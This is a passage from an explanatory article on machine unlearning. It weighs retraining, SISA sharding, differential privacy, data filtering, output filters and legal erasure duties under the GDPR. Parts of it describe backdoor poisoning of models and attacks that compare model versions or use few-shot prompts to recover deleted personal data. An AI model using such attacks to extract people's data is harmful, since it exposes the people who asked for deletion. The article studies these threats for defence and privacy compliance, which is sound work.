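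Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. When both versions were trained with noise, the AUC on logistic regression fell to around 0.5. The noise also lowers accuracy, and a developer can't add it to an old version that people already have. Wu and colleagues added noise only when training the new version, but enough noise to remove most of the attack's advantage left the new model barely better on the retained text than the pretrained model it started from. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* found the best balance between privacy and accuracy with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

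Wu and colleagues also tried adding unrelated text to the retraining data, so that the deletion would not be the only difference between the model versions. Even adding ten times as much text as was deleted reduced extraction only slightly, and it more than doubled the compute needed for retraining.

Withholding the old version addresses the cause more directly. A company that hosts its own model can switch off the old version when it releases the new one, but customers then have to retest any product built on the old version, and attackers may have already saved its outputs. A developer who has published the weights can't take them back. Withholding the new version would also prevent comparisons, but would leave everyone with a model that still contains the data.

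## When is unlearning the right choice, in engineering and in law?

For personal data, unlearning works best as a stopgap that reduces leakage from a hosted model until the developer next retrains it. For backdoors, it can be better than retraining, which fails when the developer has missed some of the poisoned data. Whether unlearning satisfies a legal request for erasure is unsettled and probably depends on who has access to the model's weights.

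### Retraining in full or in parts

Full retraining can take far more computing than approximate unlearning. *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, cites a language model with seven billion parameters that took 184,000 GPU-hours to train (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). After about one GPU-hour of an approximate unlearning method, the model appeared to have forgotten the Harry Potter books.

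A developer who retrains regularly anyway can leave the deleted data out of the next run at almost no extra cost, but the data stays in the current model until then. Under European law, a company normally has one month to act on a request and can extend this by two more.

SISA reduces the computation needed for each deletion by training separate models on parts of the data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, call these parts shards and put each example in exactly one. No information passes between the models during training. Each shard is divided into slices, and its model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on. The developer saves the weights before adding each slice. To delete an example, the developer restores the weights saved before its slice was added and retrains only that model from there.

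Suppose there are 20 shards of equal size and training time is proportional to the amount of data. Retraining one model then costs 5% of the original training. Slices save a little more. If each shard has R slices and every stage makes the same number of passes, the j-th stage trains on j slices. Deleting an example from slice k means repeating stages k to R. Averaged over all the slices, this comes to

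(2R + 1) / (3R)

of the work for that shard. With ten slices it is 70%, so one deletion costs about 3.5% of the original training. For a model that took 184,000 GPU-hours, that is still about 6,400.

The saving shrinks as deletions spread. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes a version that assigns examples to shards at random. If the developer handles k deletions together, the expected share of the S shards that need retraining is

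1 − (1 − 1/S)^k

| Deletions handled together | Shards to retrain, out of 20 (%) | Shards to retrain, out of 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 23 | 5 |
| 20 | 64 | 18 |
| 50 | 92 | 39 |
| 100 | 99 | 63 |

*Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists this among SISA's limitations. A single person's request can cause the same problem. If their phone number appears on 20 pages scattered at random across the shards, the developer has to retrain about 13 of the 20 models. Keeping all the pages about a person in one shard would avoid this, but the developer would have to know whom each page is about before training.

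Using more shards makes deletions easier but leaves each model with less training data. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), SISA stays accurate on simple tasks but on complex ones needs help from a technique such as transfer learning. Transfer learning starts each model from one already trained on other data, so deleting anything from that data would affect every shard.

SISA is poorly suited to removing backdoors. If an attacker's 500 images are spread at random across 20 shards, each shard gets about 25 of them. Removing them all means retraining all 20 models, which saves nothing over full retraining, and any poisoned images the developer hasn't found stay in the training data.

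### Cleaning the data before training

Personal data that never reaches the model can't leak from its weights. To keep it out, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, suggests skipping websites that typically hold certain kinds of data, filtering what remains by its form, and replacing real data with synthetic data where possible. These suggestions appear in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), released for consultation in July.

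Filters of this kind catch strings with a recognisable format, such as email addresses. Names are harder to catch because they have no fixed format. If someone asks for deletion after training, filtering can't remove their data from the existing model, though it can help keep the data out of the next one.

Removing duplicates targets one cause of memorisation. If a footer with a phone number appears on a thousand pages, keeping only one copy gives the model far fewer chances to learn the number. But a model can still memorise a string that occurs in a single document, especially if the document repeats it.

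Removing duplicates does little against a backdoor, because five hundred different photographs with the same white corner are not duplicates. Filtering could work very well if the developer had a reliable detector, since it would remove the poisoned examples before the model learned from them. But a few hundred poisoned documents are hard to find among many millions.

### What differential privacy guarantees

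Differentially private training limits in advance how much any one record can affect the model, using the same ε and δ as the definition of approximate unlearning. Let A be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every collection M of possible models,

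P(A(D) is in M) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) is in M) + δ

The training program caps each example's influence on each step and adds random noise. The smaller ε and δ are, the less the resulting model depends on whether a given record was included.

This limits every membership inference attack, regardless of the attacker's skill or other knowledge. If an attack wrongly flags a fraction f of the records that were not in the training data, it can correctly identify at most a fraction e^ε · f + δ of those that were. For f = 0.1%, and ignoring δ, which is usually tiny, the attacker can identify at most 0.74% of the members when ε = 2. When ε = 6, the limit is 40%, which is a weak guarantee, although real attacks may identify far fewer members.

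The differential privacy guarantee at a given ε covers a single record. For a person with k records, ε is multiplied by k, so a patient with three hospital reports in the training data of a model trained at ε = 2 has only the protection of ε = 6. The guarantee also does not prevent the model from revealing something about a person that could be inferred from other people's records.

If training limits each record's influence on the model, there is less to remove later. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that some researchers think a model trained this way wouldn't need unlearning at all. Such training might ease worries about leaks, but it wouldn't satisfy people who never agreed to the use of their data.

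The guarantee provides almost no protection against backdoors, because an attacker relies on hundreds of records that all train the model to follow the same rule. Capping and noise may still weaken a backdoor in practice, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

### A comparison on hospital records

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues compared differential privacy with three alternatives. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write a follow-up plan for each patient. Names appeared in the text the models read but not in the plans they learned to write.

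The alternatives all work on the names directly:

- UnDial, an unlearning method, lowers the model's score for each token of a name and trains the model to match the adjusted probabilities. Unlike gradient ascent, it has a definite target.
- Regularisation applies the same idea during fine-tuning, by alternating it with ordinary training.
- Preference training uses DPO to make the model prefer a text with the personal data masked over the original.

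To test for leakage, the researchers gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter, then counted how often its most likely continuation was the right name. The task score measures how closely the generated plans resemble the real ones, with a maximum of 1. Results for the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter models are averaged over several runs, while those for the 8-billion-parameter models come from single runs.

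| Training | 1B: task score | Names reproduced | 8B: task score | Names reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.523 | 25 | 0.399 | 83 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 46 | 0.739 | 48 |
| Differential privacy | 0.701 | 27 | 0.715 | 50 |
| UnDial | 0.700 | 29 | 0.635 | 51 |
| Preference training | 0.721 | 31 | 0.701 | 3 |

Regularisation did much worse. In a single run with the smaller model, it scored 0.677 on the task and reproduced names 6,841 times, though only 142 different ones.

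Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best methods reduced direct memorisation by only about 40%, from 46 to 27. The methods may have worked better than this suggests. The first row of the table shows that the original model, which had never seen the hospital's records, still got 25 names right, presumably by guessing from the context and the first letter. Compared with that baseline, all three methods removed most of what fine-tuning had added on the smaller model. The evidence is thin, because the count after ordinary fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 26 between runs.

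The researchers also counted how often the models produced anyone's name from the dataset without being given a first letter as a hint. Differential privacy had the lowest count, with 327 cases on average, compared with 1,562 after ordinary fine-tuning, 1,631 after UnDial and 1,343 after preference training. But the original model produced 1,940. Many of these names must be common ones that any German text would suggest, so the count is a poor measure of memorisation. The models trained with differential privacy also sometimes repeated themselves, which may have lowered their total.

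Preference training stood out on the larger model. When the researchers sampled 32 continuations per prompt, without giving the first letter, the preference-trained model produced 14 correct names, compared with 226 after ordinary fine-tuning. It also produced far fewer than the original model, so it had probably learned to avoid names in general. That protects patients from casual questions, but in the Enron experiments a few examples in the prompt undid the effect of DPO.

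None of the 6,000 names in UnDial's forget set were among the names tested, so the comparison measures whether unlearning some people's names protects other people. It doesn't measure whether unlearning removed the names in the forget set, so a developer can't use it to judge how well unlearning handles a deletion request.

### Filtering the answers

An output filter checks the model's answers before the user sees them and blocks or edits those that contain, for example, a particular phone number. It doesn't change the model, so it doesn't harm the model's abilities, and it can start working on the day a request arrives. Hutson and colleagues give OpenAI's Moderation API as an example. They warn that filters miss new ways of disclosing the same information and sometimes block lawful speech.

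Bogen and colleagues point out that an operator may have to keep a piece of information in order to block it. If someone asks a company to forget their number, the company may end up storing it on a list of forbidden numbers. Filters also offer no protection once the weights are public.

How well a filter works against a backdoor depends on what the backdoor does. A filter can look for a fixed command or gibberish, but to catch a stop sign mislabelled as "speed limit", it must be able to identify the sign on its own.

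### Does unlearning satisfy a request for erasure?

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds. For example, a company may no longer need the data, may have used it unlawfully, or may have relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. Exceptions include legal obligations and some research. The right plainly covers the copy in a company's training set. Whether it also covers a model trained on that copy depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

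The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) addressed that question at the request of the Irish authority. The board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because its weights may still hold information that someone can extract, so authorities have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that someone could extract their data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. The test considers all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost and the technology available.

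This test covers "every person", so a good average isn't enough. That matters because unlearning protects people with rare details less well. Passing a set of known attacks proves resistance only to those attacks. The EDPB also says that authorities may demand more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. By this standard, the case for a hosted model that no longer reveals an address to any prompt may be reasonable. The case for a published model is much weaker if 50 training examples bring the address back, since that attack takes little effort.

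Anonymity is also a property of the whole model, so unlearning one person's data can't make a model anonymous when it still holds data about thousands of others. But that person only needs the model to retain nothing about them. The opinion doesn't specify how a company should prove this. It mentions unlearning mainly as a voluntary safeguard that can help a company justify training on personal data without consent. For instance, a company could let people report that a model has reproduced their data. The company could then repeat the prompt and assess which unlearning techniques might fix the problem.

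Later guidance was still in draft in autumn 2026. The July guidelines on web scraping mention limiting memorisation as one safeguard among many, alongside deleting or anonymising the collected data as soon as possible. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) were open for comment until 30 October. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) explains that under this draft the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is likely to use to identify people. If authorities applied this to models, an unlearned model might be anonymous for a customer who can only send prompts but not for one who has the weights.

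### The case for accepting reasonable efforts

Bogen and colleagues argue that people debating unlearning confuse removal, which ends the training data's influence on the weights, with suppression, which stops the model from producing certain outputs. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

A model may infer someone's illness without having trained on their medical record, if a user supplies their age and address and the model has learned from similar people. It may also retain everything it learned about a person it refuses to discuss. Whether it matters more to remove the data or to prevent its disclosure depends on the complaint. Removal may be enough for someone who never consented to the use of their data, even if the model can still make inferences from lawfully collected data. Someone who gets phone calls from strangers needs the model to stop giving out their number.

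They also question whether anyone can define the forget set properly. If a person asks an image generator's developer to delete their photographs, it is unclear whether the request covers family pictures, or pictures of crowds in which they appear in the background. Retraining from scratch doesn't resolve this, because the developer still has to decide what to leave out.

They conclude from this that perfect results are the wrong standard. A regulator could expect a company to make its best efforts to remove the training data and suppress related outputs, and not seek large fines if the model still sometimes produces something close to that data. The EU's Court of Justice set a precedent in 2019 when it accepted that Google could comply with removal requests by hiding search results in the relevant countries, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. It was enough to "seriously discourage"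 people from reaching the links by searching for the person's name.

The comparison with search is limited because removal from a language model is harder to check and enforce. A search engine's operator controls its index, and anyone can check a removal by searching for the name. With a language model, there are countless prompts to check, and a developer that has published the weights cannot control the copies others have downloaded.

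Hutson and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about unlearning, but they don't think it should be used alone. They would combine exact methods for legally important deletions and approximate methods for smaller repairs with output filters and differential privacy during training. They note that authorities have given no definitive guidance on how complete the forgetting must be. They think regulators might accept a remote chance of leakage if a company used state-of-the-art methods, but would probably not accept a model that still gives out someone's exact home address.

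Bogen and colleagues' main argument for unlearning is proportionality. The alternative in serious cases is to destroy the model, as when the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' images. That makes sense when a company has built a model on data it should never have used. But destroying a model because one person out of millions has asked for deletion would harm everyone who relies on it, and they consider requiring this an extreme reading of Article 17.

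Under a reasonable-efforts standard, running an unlearning program could become a formality. Hutson and colleagues acknowledge that a company could comply on paper while the person's data still leaks. It would be fairer to judge the effort by how well the model resists attacks that people with access to it could carry out. Unlearning with gradient ascent and testing the result with a few direct questions might then be reasonable for an internal tool, but not for a model that anyone can download.

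Under any standard, it is hard to prove that a company has deleted the data's influence from a model. Hutson and colleagues suggest that SISA makes deletions easier to audit, because an auditor with the model from before and after a deletion can check that the company retrained the right part. But an attacker with both versions can use the same comparison to find out whose record was deleted, so a regulator would need to keep the old version confidential.

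These laws don't help with backdoors. A poisoned training image of a frog with a white corner isn't personal data, so the GDPR gives no one a right to have it erased. A developer can therefore choose a repair for a backdoored model purely by how well it works.

### Use in deployed models

None of the experiments or legal analyses above documents a developer using unlearning on a deployed model, whether to answer a deletion request or to remove a backdoor. Researchers ran the experiments on test models or on their own copies of released ones. Hutson and colleagues write that for the largest models unlearning "may be more theoretical than practical" for now, and that many providers default to cheaper approximate methods or to suppression.

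Someone may still have done it without saying so. A company that found a backdoor in its product would have little reason to announce it, and publicising a deletion could draw attention to the person who asked for it.
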